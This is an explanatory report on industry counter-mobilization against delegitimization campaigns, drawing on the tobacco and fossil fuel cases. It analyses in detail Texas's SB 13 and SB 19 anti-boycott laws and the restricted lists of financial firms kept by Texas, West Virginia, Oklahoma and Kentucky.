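# Anti-ESG laws and industry counter-mobilization against delegitimization campaigns

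## Campaigns to delegitimize an industry, and how industries respond

A delegitimization campaign is an organized effort to make an industry socially unacceptable, so that others refuse to fund, join, insure or defend it. Campaigners have targeted tobacco companies, arms makers, firms that did business in apartheid South Africa and, since about 2012, producers of coal, oil and gas. Their immediate aim is usually exclusion, in which a bank, investor, insurer or other institution decides not to deal with the industry. The best-known form of exclusion is divestment, in which investors sell their shares or bonds in an industry for moral reasons. Banks can also exclude an industry by refusing to lend to it.

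Industries targeted by delegitimization campaigns often organize a response with their political allies. The response can involve politics, legal action or public relations, and anti-ESG laws are its most visible recent result in the United States. ESG refers to the environmental, social and governance criteria that some investors and lenders use alongside financial ones. Anti-ESG laws restrict the use of these criteria or penalize firms for using them. One type, the anti-boycott law, denies state business or investment to firms that the state judges to be boycotting a protected industry. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, Texas passed the first such law in 2021, and 35 other states have since legislated on ESG and finance, some against ESG and some in favor of it.

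Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, already spend money on elections. The history of tobacco and fossil fuels offers limited evidence about whether AI companies would go further if institutions began to shun them.

### From stigma to regulation

These campaigns are meant to work in four steps. Campaigners attach a stigma to the industry. Institutions that care about their own reputations then exclude it. Exclusion raises the industry's costs and leaves it with fewer allies, and having fewer allies makes it easier for governments to regulate. Wander and Malone (2003), who studied how tobacco companies fought divestment, describe the activists' aims similarly, as making capital more expensive, cutting the industry off from commercial partners and political patrons, and publicizing its conduct. The campaigners attack corporate legitimacy, which McDaniel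 and Malone (2012), in *The Big Why*, define as the general perception that a company's actions fit shared norms of behavior. Once the public withdraws that approval, the company's practices become a problem for others to address.

Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, reject the common view that divestment changes a company's conduct by causing it financial hardship. They estimate that university endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion, of which 2 to 5 percent was in fossil fuel shares. If all of these institutions divested fully, they would sell $240 billion to $600 billion of shares and perhaps half that amount again in debt. Investors without moral objections would buy most of it, some of them gladly if the price dipped. Most institutions also never divest. After three decades of campaigning against tobacco,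 only about 80 organizations, out of probably more than 1,000, had substantially divested.

Ansar and colleagues make two exceptions. Coal shares trade less freely than those of the oil majors, so sellers have more trouble finding buyers. Bank lending is also more concentrated than share ownership, so campaigners can cut off one source of credit by persuading a fairly small number of large banks. Even then, they expect the loss of credit to stop marginal projects but not to threaten companies' survival.

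Ansar and colleagues argue that the serious damage comes from the stigma itself. Suppliers, customers and potential employees keep away, and politicians prefer to be seen with cleaner firms. Investors with no moral view may still decide that a carbon tax has become more likely and lower their estimates of the industry's future profits. In almost every campaign the researchers reviewed, from tobacco to Darfur, campaigners succeeded in lobbying for restrictive legislation. That finding needs some caution because WWF-UK, an environmental charity, helped to pay for the work, and a law that follows a campaign may have had other causes.

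There is better evidence that stigma drives away a company's allies. McDonnell and Werner (2016), in *Blacklisted Businesses*, studied companies that activists had boycotted. After a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited its people to appear less often, and the government awarded it fewer contracts. These boycotts targeted single firms, so the result may not apply to a whole industry that banks refuse to serve. It is also unclear how far the politicians really retreat. Brooks, in *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, an interview with Werner, describes them as backing away "at least publicly". The same two researchers found in *Into the Dark* that boycotted companies gave less through their political action committees, whose donations are public, while their chief executives gave more in their own names and the companies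 spent more on lobbying. The firms lost some open allies and moved their political effort to where activists and shareholders could see less of it, which falls short of losing influence.

Regulation can also cause an industry to lose standing and investors. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, a study of the tobacco company Philip Morris International, attributes much of the industry's loss of standing to advertising bans, plain packaging, and a treaty article that protects health policy from the industry's interests. According to Ansar and colleagues, the American pension funds that began to sell tobacco shares in the mid-1990s did so partly because the Food and Drug Administration's 1994 move toward regulating the industry had made its profits less certain. The four steps are better understood as a loop that a campaign can enter at several points.

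### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco is the longer of the two cases. American campaigners began to win limits on smoking in public places in the 1970s, and in the 1980s health organizations, including the American Cancer Society, sold tobacco holdings that they considered contrary to their missions. Harvard announced in 1990 that it had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments. In the mid-1990s, states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. Divestment campaigns had mixed results. SourceWatch's *Divestment of tobacco industry funds*, a wiki page and therefore a less reliable source, reports that six of twelve leading medical schools divested between 1989 and 2001, and that seven states did so between 1996 and 2000, while attempts in at least 18 others failed. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* reports that by August 2024 some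 210 institutions, with more than $18 trillion under management, had signed a pledge to withhold investment, insurance and other financial services from tobacco companies.

The fossil fuel campaign copied the one against apartheid South Africa. In 2012 the climate group 350.org asked institutions to freeze new investment in fossil fuel companies immediately and to sell their existing holdings within five years. Its founder, Bill McKibben, wrote in *Rolling Stone* that July that he hoped to challenge the industry through moral outrage. Ansar and colleagues saw three waves in earlier divestment campaigns, with religious groups and health bodies selling first, universities and cities second, and the wider market last. By October 2013 they thought the fossil fuel campaign was entering the second wave. Over the following decade several large banks limited lending for coal mining and Arctic drilling.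 This changed the politics because large banks also sell state governments' bonds and manage public money, and state legislators could take that business away.

### Seven kinds of response

The table sorts the main responses by the step of the campaign each one tries to stop. Savell, Gilmore and Fooks (2014), in *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?*, instead sorted the tobacco industry's behavior by tactic and argument. Their classification is good for recognizing a response but tells a reader less about what the campaign loses if the response works.

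| Response | Whom it targets | Step it tries to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizing those who exclude | Banks, asset managers, insurers | Exclusion |
| Copying laws across states | Legislators elsewhere, and through them national firms | Exclusion |
| Simulating public support | Voters and legislators | Stigma, loss of allies |
| Offering a compromise | Moderate critics, regulators | Regulation |
| Suing critics | Campaigners, researchers, journalists | Stigma |
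| Criminalizing protest | Protesters at industrial sites | Stigma, added costs |
| Spending on elections | Candidates and sitting legislators | Loss of allies, regulation |

Penalties make it expensive for an institution to exclude an industry. Under Texas Senate Bill 13, for instance, a financial firm that the state judges to be boycotting energy companies can lose state business. Laws to discourage exclusion are older than the term ESG. According to SourceWatch, the tobacco industry promoted laws in the 1990s that would bar managers of public funds from considering social concerns, and some states passed laws that made tobacco divestment difficult. Copying a law across states increases the pressure on a national bank, which can more easily afford to lose business in one state than in fifteen. To spread such a law, an organization writes a model bill for legislators in many states to introduce,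 and each adoption adds to the cost of exclusion.

Lawsuits and protest laws put pressure on the people who create the stigma. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, mainly burdens a critic with legal costs and risk, so the company can benefit without winning. Critical infrastructure protest laws raise the penalties for trespass or damage at listed facilities, and states often adopted them after protests against pipelines. The threat of a felony charge discourages blockades, which delay construction and attract media coverage.

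A front group argues an industry's case while appearing independent of the industry that created or funded it. The tobacco industry's National Smokers Alliance, built by a public relations firm, operated from 1994 to 1999 and spoke for adult smokers against regulation and higher taxes. It was presumably meant to change what politicians believed about voters, since legislators will defend a stigmatized industry more readily if a large and angry constituency seems to support it. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the group, concludes that it succeeded only in some campaigns.

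An industry that compromises accepts some change and tries to limit it. The tobacco industry proposed "accommodation", under which smokers and non-smokers would share indoor space, as an alternative to smoking bans. Philip Morris's Project Sunrise included a plan to work with moderate opponents and isolate the rest. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes an international attempt at compromise by British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International. Between 1999 and 2001, the companies developed a voluntary global code, with an independent body to audit it, which they hoped would serve as an alternative to a binding tobacco treaty.

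Election spending is the last step in the chain because it directly targets the people who vote on regulation. Industries usually spend through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI companies and their investors have funded several since 2025.

Outsiders can see all seven, at least eventually. Much of what tobacco companies did about divestment was less visible. Wander and Malone describe an "insider" game in which senior executives used shared board memberships, old school ties and professional societies to reach decision-makers, directly or through surrogates. This never stopped the campaigns permanently, but it weakened their momentum at key moments. The companies also kept funding university research, which Malone, in a 2004 report by the University of California, San Francisco, called "a way the industry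 tries to buy legitimacy".

Ansar and colleagues argue that responding aggressively, or playing "hardball", deepens the stigma because it draws attention to companies that appear unrepentant. If they are right, a penalty on banks could reduce exclusion and still make the industry less popular. They also expect the stigma to fall unevenly, with a few companies becoming scapegoats while others distance themselves from the industry. Firms in the same industry may therefore disagree about how to respond.

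### The limits of reasoning from a few cases

Two industries are a very small sample, and these two were included because they fought back. Anyone who studies only such cases will conclude that exclusion produces backlash. Ansar and colleagues list munitions, adult services and gaming among the other targets of twentieth-century divestment campaigns. An estimate of how often counter-mobilization follows exclusion would have to include those industries too, whether or not they fought back.

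Companies lobby all the time, so a front group or a super PAC is, by itself, weak evidence that an industry is responding to stigma. When Massachusetts moved to make tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked through trade associations and other businesses to create an appearance of broad local opposition, and it polled the public to learn which industries would be the most useful allies. *Hiding in the Shadows*, the study of this episode, notes that tobacco companies had used the same strategy against cigarette taxes, smoke-free laws and health care bills. An ordinary threat of regulation is enough to explain this behavior, even if no bank had refused the companies a loan.

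Scholars of AI governance have relied heavily on one historical precedent, nuclear weapons and power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that work, credits the analogy with widening the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Comparing AI with tobacco and fossil fuels can help in a similar way by showing which responses are available to a rich industry under attack, but it gives very little basis for estimating how likely each one is.

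The most direct evidence that exclusion caused a response is an internal document that gives exclusion as the reason. An unusually large number of internal tobacco industry documents are public because litigation forced the companies to release them. Wander and Malone found more than 1,100 documents relevant to divestment, and Tobacco in Australia's *The tobacco industry in Australian society* reports that such files show the industry feared further stigma from divestment and tried to obstruct it. No comparable public archive exists for AI companies.

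The design of a response can also suggest what prompted it. A law that penalizes banks for refusing to lend to oil companies would have little point if nobody believed that banks were refusing, so anti-boycott laws are the easiest of the seven to connect with exclusion. Even then, legislators may have their own partisan reasons for passing such a law, and the industry may not have asked for it.

Evidence that exclusion caused the other responses has to come mostly from timing and comparison. The response should follow the exclusion, not merely a new regulatory proposal, and it should be strongest among the companies that lost the most credit, insurance or investment. It should also be larger than the response of similar companies that face similar regulation but aren't shunned. McDonnell and Werner could look for changes across many boycotted firms, which is much closer to a test than a history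 of one industry. Election spending by AI companies would need the same kind of comparison. If such spending rises just as fast in industries that face new rules but no stigma, exclusion doesn't explain the increase.

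## How the Texas law against energy boycotts works

Texas Senate Bill 13 (SB 13) requires state pension and school funds to sell their shares in financial firms that boycott energy companies. It also bars state and local governments from signing most large contracts with a company unless the company promises in writing that it doesn't boycott energy companies. The Legislature gave the bill final approval on May 28, 2021, by 28 to 3 in the Senate and 121 to 26 in the House, and it took effect that September. The law became a model for other states, according to *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*, a memorandum by Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, lawyers at Latham & Watkins. A federal judge barred Texas from enforcing it in February 2026, and the state's acting comptroller promised to appeal.

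### What counts as a boycott

Both parts of the law depend on one definition, which begins by listing the conduct it covers: refusing to deal with a company, ending business with it, or otherwise taking "any action" intended to penalize it, harm it economically or limit commercial relations with it. The phrase "any action" is broad. A bank that keeps all its oil clients but caps what it lends them is arguably limiting commercial relations. The scope of the intent requirement is less clear. Grammatically, it applies to "any action", and the word "otherwise" suggests that refusals and terminations must have the same hostile intent, but legislators never spelled this out.

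The firm must also be acting because the other company explores for, produces, uses, transports, sells or manufactures fossil fuel energy and has not pledged to meet environmental standards stricter than federal and state law. A bank that refuses to lend to oil companies without a net-zero plan is therefore the clearest target. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that Phil King, the Republican who led the bill in the House, told colleagues that investors were trying to cut off money from businesses that refused to adopt "extreme anti-fossil fuel policy". The wording less clearly covers a bank that turns away every coal company, because some of those companies may have made such a pledge, and the law, read literally, would not protect them.

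In other respects the protected group is huge, because the definition covers companies that use fossil fuel energy, and almost every business does. It also covers companies that merely do business with a fossil fuel company, so a bank could be boycotting if it refused to deal with a drilling contractor, or even with another lender because of its oil loans.

None of this is a boycott if the firm had an "ordinary business purpose", which legislators left undefined. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 13* included the phrase when Senator Brian Birdwell filed it. A Senate committee removed it in the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 13* (2021), which instead required the action to be "solely or primarily" intended to penalize. The conference committee that reconciled the House and Senate versions restored the original phrase.

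The two wordings differ on mixed motives. Suppose a bank drops a driller partly because the loan looks risky and partly to please shareholders who worry about the climate. Under the committee's wording, an official would have had to decide which motive was the main one. Under the wording that became law, one real business purpose ought to be enough, however much the bank's directors also dislike oil. The bank still has to convince an official that the purpose was real and ordinary.

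### Selling shares in listed firms

The divestment part of the law applies only to publicly traded financial companies, though Birdwell's original bill would have covered companies of every kind. Six state investors have to comply: the retirement systems for state employees, teachers, municipal workers, county and district workers and emergency services workers, and the Permanent School Fund, an endowment for public schools. Four of these managed about $273 billion in 2021, according to figures in The Texas Tribune, and the teachers' system held nearly $165 billion of that.

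The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, keeps a restricted list of firms that boycott energy companies and must update it at least once a year. He may rely on public information, including material from nonprofit groups and research firms, and may ask a firm to verify in writing that it isn't boycotting. Glenn Hegar, then the comptroller, sent the first such requests to 19 companies in March 2022, according to Baker McKenzie's *Summary of Texas Government Code Chapter 809*. The comptroller may accept a firm's answer without further inquiry but doesn't have to accept it.

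| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 60 days after the comptroller's request | The firm verifies in writing that it does not boycott, or the comptroller presumes that it does |
| 30 days after a fund receives the list | The fund reports which listed firms it holds, and then sends each one a notice |
| 90 days after the firm receives the notice | The firm stops boycotting and leaves the list, or it becomes subject to divestment |
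| 180 days after the notice | The fund has sold at least half of its holding, unless it judges a later date more prudent |
| 360 days after the notice | The fund has sold all of it |

The notice also invites the firm to clarify its dealings with energy companies. A firm that stops boycotting and later starts again doesn't get another 90 days. Funds may not buy shares in a firm on the list.

The funds can keep shares they own indirectly, through a mutual fund or private equity fund, but they must write to the managers and ask them to drop the listed firms or set up a similar fund without them. A fund can also stop selling if it has "clear and convincing evidence" that divestment would reduce the value of its assets or make a portfolio that follows a benchmark depart from it. It must then justify this in a written report to the comptroller, the attorney general and the leaders of both legislative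 chambers, and update the report every six months.

The benchmark exemption may be easier to meet than it sounds. If the managers of a portfolio that tracks a stock index sell their shares in a large bank that belongs to the index, the portfolio will usually be expected to stray from the index at least slightly. The funds may not need this exemption, because another section frees them from any requirement they consider inconsistent with their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to invest in their members' interests. That section sets no standard of evidence and requires no report. *New Texas law protects energy companies*, an early note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, questioned whether a law with an exception for investment losses would have "any bite".

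The law protects officials who do sell. It exempts the comptroller and the funds from any conflicting legal obligation when they act under the divestment part, and it bars private lawsuits over decisions made under that part, including claims for breach of fiduciary duty. For example, a retired teacher who believes that a forced sale shrank the pension fund has no claim under state law. Anyone who sues anyway must pay the other side's costs.

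### Promises in public contracts

The contracting part of the law also covers companies outside finance. It applies to any company with at least 10 full-time employees, other than a sole proprietorship, when a state agency or local government buys goods or services from it for $100,000 or more in public money. The contract must contain the company's written verification that it does not boycott energy companies and will not do so during the contract's term. The Texas Legislature moved this part from Chapter 2274 of the Government Code to Chapter 2276 in 2023, so older documents cite Chapter 2274.

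Here the company classifies itself, and the comptroller's list has no formal role. A bank could be on the list and still sign the verification if it believed the comptroller was wrong. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have closed this gap in SB 13 by making contractors also verify that they were not listed firms or affiliates of listed banks.

In practice the attorney general's office connected the two parts. In *Additional Requirements for Statutory Representations and Covenants* (Texas Attorney General, 2023), a letter to the lawyers who handle public bonds, the office said that the comptroller's finding was not binding, but that it would give the finding "great weight" and would probably agree with it. Brock's *All Bond Counsel Letter* (2022) had already cited the 60-day presumption in guidance on contractors whose verifications were under review. A bank that ignores a letter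 from the comptroller could therefore endanger its bond business as well as its place in state portfolios.

A government can skip the verification if it determines that asking for it would conflict with its legal duties in issuing debt or managing funds. But a city needs the attorney general's approval to issue bonds, so it would be unwise to use the exemption for them unless it expected him to agree.

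### The firearms law and the bond market

The Senate gave final approval to a companion law that protects the gun industry on the same day that SB 13 cleared its last votes. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 19* (SB 19) was more contentious, passing 19 to 12 in the Senate and 86 to 60 in the House. It has no list or divestment requirement. A company seeking a public contract must verify that it has no policy or practice that discriminates against gun and ammunition businesses, shooting ranges or their trade associations, and that it won't discriminate during the contract. The thresholds are again 10 full-time employees and $100,000. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm wrote in *Texas* (NRA-ILA, 2021) that supporters did not want tax money to benefit corporations that were working to erode gun rights.

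SB 19 defines discrimination as refusing or ending business "based solely on" a company's status as a firearm business. Stores and online platforms may still decline to sell guns. A bank may refuse a gun company for a "traditional business reason", but the reason must be specific to that customer. SB 13 doesn't put that limit on an ordinary business purpose.

This limit mattered almost at once, because some banks would finance gun companies in general but not those that sold certain weapons or sold to younger buyers. Their lawyers could argue that such a policy wasn't based *solely* on status. The Texas Attorney General's *Contract Verifications Required by Senate Bills 13 and 19* (2021) rejected that argument. Leslie Brock, who ran the office's public finance division, wrote that selling firearms is what makes a company a firearm business, so a bank that objects to the type of gun or the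 age of the buyer is objecting to the company's status. She also ruled out policies against a whole class of sellers, even if a bank had based them on its experience with similar customers. This second point follows fairly directly from the words "specific to the customer", but the first is harder to accept, because a bank that lends to other gun makers must have some reason besides status for refusing this one.

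Both laws reach city and school bonds through the underwriter, a bank that buys a government's new bonds and resells them to investors, though neither law singles out those bonds. When a school district borrows to build a school, it signs a purchase contract with an underwriter, and the attorney general's office treats this as a contract for goods or services. That classification isn't obvious, because the underwriter pays the district, although it also earns a fee or a margin for its work. Underwriters used to protect themselves by giving their promises only "to the extent" that the agreement was such a contract, but the attorney general banned that qualification in a 2023 letter. The wording of the two laws gives the office's reading some support. SB 13's exemption mentions the issuance of debt, and SB 19 lets the comptroller waive its requirements for the state's own short-term notes if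 they would prevent a large enough sale. Neither provision would be much use if the laws never applied to borrowing.

The attorney general's interpretation of the law matters because Texas governments can't issue bonds without the office's approval. State agencies, cities, counties, school districts and public universities must submit their bonds to the office before issuing them, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Bond Review*. An approved bond is "valid and incontestable" except on grounds in the Texas Constitution, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Texas Attorney General Issues DEI Advisory Opinion*. No investor wants a bond without that protection, so the office can enforce its interpretation by withholding approval, without having to persuade a court. A school district that has to keep to a construction schedule has little reason to contest that interpretation.

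Underwriters tried to limit their exposure by stating what they took the vague terms to mean. In July 2021 Fredric Weber, a Houston bond lawyer, asked the office whether underwriters could attach such explanations to their verifications. Brock refused, writing that they had to verify that they complied with the law itself, "not with what underwriters understand the law to mean". Clayton Holland, another bond lawyer, complained in Bond Case Briefs' *Firearm, Fossil Fuels Laws Feed Uncertainty in Texas Muni Market* (2022) that parts of SB 13 were unclear and that the attorney general was preventing firms from offering an interpretation. A bank had to sign without knowing what "ordinary business purpose" meant or being able to record its own best guess. Five large underwriters left the market after the laws took effect.

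The 2023 letter went further by requiring the promises to remain in force after the contract ended, until the deadline for a breach-of-contract suit had passed. If the office decided after signing that an underwriter was a boycotter, the government could still sell its bonds, and the bank would remain liable for a false promise. The change moved the risk to the banks and protected schools and cities from losing a sale at the last minute.

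### Borrowed from the Israel-boycott laws

Much of SB 13 came from House Bill 89, a 2017 Texas law, also written by King, to keep public money from companies that boycott Israel. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, the think tank that promoted the energy bill, described it in *Energy Discrimination Bill Will Safeguard Texas Economy, Retirees* as modeled on the 2017 law. Jason Isaac, who ran the foundation's energy project, summed up the idea as "If you boycott Texas energy, Texas will boycott you."

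Texas's earlier law against boycotts of Israel, like SB 13, had one part on contracts and one on investments. In the House committee's version, it also defined a boycott as refusing to deal, terminating business, or taking any action intended to penalize, harm or limit commercial relations, with an exception for "ordinary business purposes". The promise that SB 13 requires in contracts is the same sentence with "energy companies" in place of "Israel". A 2019 amendment exempted sole proprietors, companies with fewer than 10 employees and contracts under $100,000 from the Israel law, according to Palestine Legal, which tracks such laws, and SB 13's drafters copied those thresholds.

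The business exception may have mattered little in the Israel law, because a company that refuses to trade with an entire country for political reasons will rarely have a credit analysis that supports the refusal. But banks often turn down oil and coal borrowers for financial reasons, including the risk of future climate policy. When legislators put the exception into an energy law, whether it applied became the main question in almost any disputed case, and they added nothing to help officials answer it.

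### The sponsors' case and the first objections

Birdwell based his case for the bill on the oil and gas industry's importance to Texas. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), he said the industry made up nearly a third of the state's economy and funded more than 10 percent of its budget. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the House claimed that the industry accounted for 30 to 40 percent of economic activity over the previous decade. These estimates come from statements of the bill's purpose and may be too high, but Texas clearly depends heavily on the industry. Birdwell argued that a "fossil fuel discrimination movement" was denying the industry capital, which would make energy more expensive and less secure.

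The evidence that banks were already restricting credit to the industry was weaker. King told the House about an engineer who blamed "virtue signaling" by the asset manager BlackRock for a change in the capital available to oil companies. One engineer's opinion can't establish how much credit the industry had lost, or whether low oil prices better explained the loss.

Birdwell also argued that investment managers who follow political trends breach their fiduciary duty and put workers' pensions at risk. His own bill seems inconsistent with this argument. If it is wrong for a manager to sell oil shares for political reasons, it is hard to see why a pension fund should sell bank shares to defend the oil industry, and harder still to see why its members should lose the right to sue over it. Supporters could reply that funds may opt out when their fiduciary duty requires it, but this concedes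 that the law could otherwise require funds to act against their members' interests.

House Democrats objected mainly on free-speech grounds. Gene Wu, a Houston Democrat, complained that the bill punished companies for internal policies whether or not they acted on them: "We punish thought. We punish speech." He had a point about the breadth of "any action", though a bank that stops lending has done more than express an opinion. Other Democrats preferred to reward industries important to Texas rather than punish their critics. Cost got little attention in official papers. Four days before the final votes, McGinty (2021), in *Fiscal Note, 87th Legislative Regular Session*, told legislators on behalf of the state's budget board that the fiscal impact "cannot be determined".

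### A bank that stops lending to new coal mines

Suppose a bank has lost money on coal and decides to stop lending for new mines. Its risk committee writes that demand is falling and that borrowers are likely to default. The bank has refused to deal with some coal companies, which meets the conduct element, but it has an ordinary business purpose and hasn't tried to hurt anyone. On the natural reading of the statute, it can truthfully sign the verification that it doesn't boycott energy companies.

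Two years later, the bank joins an alliance of lenders that have pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero. It announces that its coal policy is part of that pledge, though it refuses the same loans as before.

A comptroller could now conclude that the bank is limiting business with coal companies because they produce coal. The bank could respond that its original credit analysis still holds, and that one ordinary business purpose is enough. It could argue that the pledge is good business, since customers and shareholders want it and tighter regulation may leave coal borrowers unable to repay. It could say that it aims to lower its own emissions figures, not to penalize miners. It could also note that its policy doesn't depend on whether a mining company has made an environmental pledge, so the policy may not fit a literal reading of the definition. The comptroller can reject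 all of these answers, even though each is plausible.

If he does, a pension fund that holds $40 million of the bank's shares directly and another $10 million through an index fund sends its notice. The bank then has 90 days to "cease boycotting", but the law doesn't specify what that would take. The bank might have to finance a mine that it expects to fail, or it might only have to leave the alliance and stop talking about the climate. If the bank does nothing, the pension fund must normally sell $20 million of its shares by day 180 and the other $20 million by day 360, but it can keep the $10 million in the index fund. The trustees could also decide that selling would violate their fiduciary duty and keep everything.

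The bank's bond business depends on a different official. Under the attorney general's policy from late 2023, membership in a net-zero alliance automatically puts a bank under review. During the review, the bank must reconfirm its promises shortly before each bond sale closes. Brock's reasoning about guns would suggest that a rule against all new coal mines is a refusal to serve a class of customers, but SB 13 lacks the phrase she relied on, "specific to the customer," so a consistent official would need another basis for that conclusion. The Bond Buyer's *Bond deals to feel weight of Texas AG's anti-DEI opinion* reports that major investment banks survived the review that began in 2023.

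The bank changed only its stated reason, and whether this matters depends on how two elected officials interpret its motives. A careful bank would keep the policy but stop announcing it, which would satisfy the state without producing any new coal loans. This might not work if the comptroller distrusted the bank's explanation. According to Duckworth and colleagues, the federal judge who ruled against the law in 2026 noted that the comptroller had listed firms despite their claims of an ordinary business purpose and had never explained why he found those claims unreliable.

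## State lists of financial firms accused of shunning fossil fuels

West Virginia, Oklahoma and Kentucky have also published restricted lists, but their state treasurers choose the firms. All three states define a boycott much as Texas does, yet the four lists are quite different. ESG Today's *Texas Judge Strikes Down Law Blacklisting Investment Firms* names 15 companies on the Texas list in early 2026, all headquartered outside the United States. The five firms on West Virginia's first list were all American.

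| State | Main evidence | Firms named | What a listed firm can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Climate alliances, ESG ratings, a survey | 10 in August 2022, including BlackRock and UBS; 15 by early 2026 | Investments by six state funds |
| West Virginia | The firm's own published policies | BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo in 2022; nine banks by November 2025 | Banking contracts with the treasurer |
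| Oklahoma | A questionnaire, votes at shareholder meetings | 13 in 2023, cut to six that August | State contracts, management of public money |
| Kentucky | Public statements and commitments, failure to reply | 11 in January 2023; 10 in January 2026 | Direct investments by state bodies |

### Getting onto a list

In Texas, Comptroller Glenn Hegar's staff first looked at firms' public climate pledges. According to E&E News' *Inside Texas' attempt to turn ESG upside down*, they started with the roughly 700 members of Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative on climate change, and kept those that had also joined the Net Zero Banking Alliance or the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. ESG Today reported when the first list came out that they also looked for firms with higher ESG ratings than their peers from the data company MSCI. A high rating could therefore help make a firm a "suspect",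 Hegar's word for the companies he investigated.

The office then surveyed hundreds of firms about their energy investments. Pledges and memberships alone did not count as a boycott, according to Texas Scorecard, a partisan news site. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *List of Financial Companies that Boycott Energy Companies* (2023) warned that a firm could invest in Texas oil and gas and still be "boycotting".

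This method is good at finding firms that talk about the climate, but the first screen would probably have missed a bank that had quietly stopped lending to drillers and never joined an alliance.

West Virginia's treasurer, Riley Moore, focused more on lending. His office reviewed the environmental and social policies of the banks it already did business with, and wrote to six whose policies seemed to restrict dealings with energy companies. Under *West Virginia Code §12-1C-3*, a firm gets 45 days' notice and has 30 days to show that it isn't boycotting energy companies. All six replied, and Moore listed five. In *Anti-Fossil Fuel Policies Make Restricted Institutions Ineligible for State Banking Contracts*, he said that each of the five had a written policy limiting certain coal business as a category, regardless of the individual company's finances.

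A written rule against coal loans is better evidence of a boycott than an alliance membership, but it can still mislead, because a bank can refuse to finance a new mine while lending heavily to the power companies that buy the coal. When Moore added four names to the list in 2024, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, pointed out that six of the nine listed banks were among the top financiers of coal-burning utilities, as Tate reported for West Virginia Public Broadcasting.

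Oklahoma relied on a questionnaire that Treasurer Todd Russ sent to 181 firms, giving them 60 days to answer, according to The Washington Times (2023). Almost 160 answered, according to the Southwest Ledger. The Oklahoma State Treasurer said the 13 firms on his first list either were boycotting fossil fuel companies or had failed to reply, so a firm could be listed without being found to boycott. At least one listed firm, WCM Investment Management, said it never received the questionnaire, according to the Southwest Ledger's *BlackRock still on state’s list of banned institutions*.

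The Frontier, an Oklahoma news site, found that seven of the 13 firms weren't publicly traded and so fell outside the law's definition of a financial company. Russ's office had no scoring system for the answers, but he said he paid particular attention to how firms had voted their clients' shares at energy companies' annual meetings. By August 2023, the Oklahoma State Treasurer's *Financial Institutions Remain on Oklahoma Treasurer's List of Restricted Companies* (2023) named only BlackRock, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan, Bank of America, State Street and the much smaller Climate First Bank.

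It is hard to judge a firm by its shareholder votes. Russ later ordered a review of how Oklahoma's own pension systems had voted in 2025. The consultants found that environmental and social proposals made up 2 percent of the votes and noted that the law did not define "ESG proposal", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *ISS files suit to block Oklahoma’s anti-ESG proxy advisory law*.

Kentucky gave the least explanation. The Kentucky State Treasurer's *Restricted Financial Companies List* cites public statements, commitments "and/or" a failure to respond, but does not specify which reasons apply to which firm, so a firm that wants to be removed has to guess why it was listed.

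### Getting off, and what listing cost

A firm's best chance to avoid the penalty comes before the state lists it. Moore spared U.S. Bancorp because it had dropped its policies against financing coal mining, coal power and pipeline construction. Chase's *West Virginia Bans Five Financial Giants Over Alleged Boycotts of Energy Industry* reports that the bank claimed to have made the change before West Virginia acted. In 2024 BMO and Fifth Third stayed off the list after telling Moore that they weren't shunning fossil fuel investments. Once listed in West Virginia, a firm must show that it has ceased "all activity" that boycotts energy companies. Kentucky, like Texas, gives a listed firm 90 days to stop before state bodies must sell their holdings in it.

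The penalties were often smaller than the announcements suggested. West Virginia's law put banking contracts at risk but did not require anyone to sell shares. In Oklahoma, The Frontier reported that Russ's office used JPMorgan for nearly all state payments, including payroll, and Bank of America for the state's payment cards. The law allowed some exceptions, and Russ did not say whether he would end either contract. A state judge permanently blocked the law in July 2024.

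Kentucky's County Employees Retirement System declined to take part. According to Ropes & Gray, its chair, Betty Pendergrass, wrote to the treasurer in February 2023 that the law's requirements were "inconsistent with its fiduciary responsibilities" and that the law's own terms therefore exempted the system. As in Texas, the law already exempted indirect holdings.

Texas funds, including the teachers' retirement system and the Permanent School Fund, sold billions of dollars of holdings to comply with the state's law against fossil fuel "boycotters", according to *Texas Climate Investing Blacklist Stays on Ice* (Wilson, 2026). Texas resumed enforcing the law in June 2026, after a federal appeals court suspended the ruling against it, according to *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action* (Pierog, 2026).

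Hegar had left by then. Governor Greg Abbott appointed Don Huffines, a former state senator who had campaigned against "woke" ideology, to take over as comptroller at the end of July 2026 (Serrano, 2026, *Gov. Abbott appoints Don Huffines to be Texas comptroller*). A new comptroller could change the list even if no bank changed its policies.

### BlackRock's listing and return

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was the most prominent firm on Hegar's first list in August 2022. It replied that it had invested more than $100 billion in Texas energy companies for its clients, according to Axios' *Texas threatens divestments from alleged energy-boycotting banks* (2022). When Kentucky listed it in January 2023, BlackRock told Fortune (2023) that it had about $276 billion invested in energy companies worldwide.

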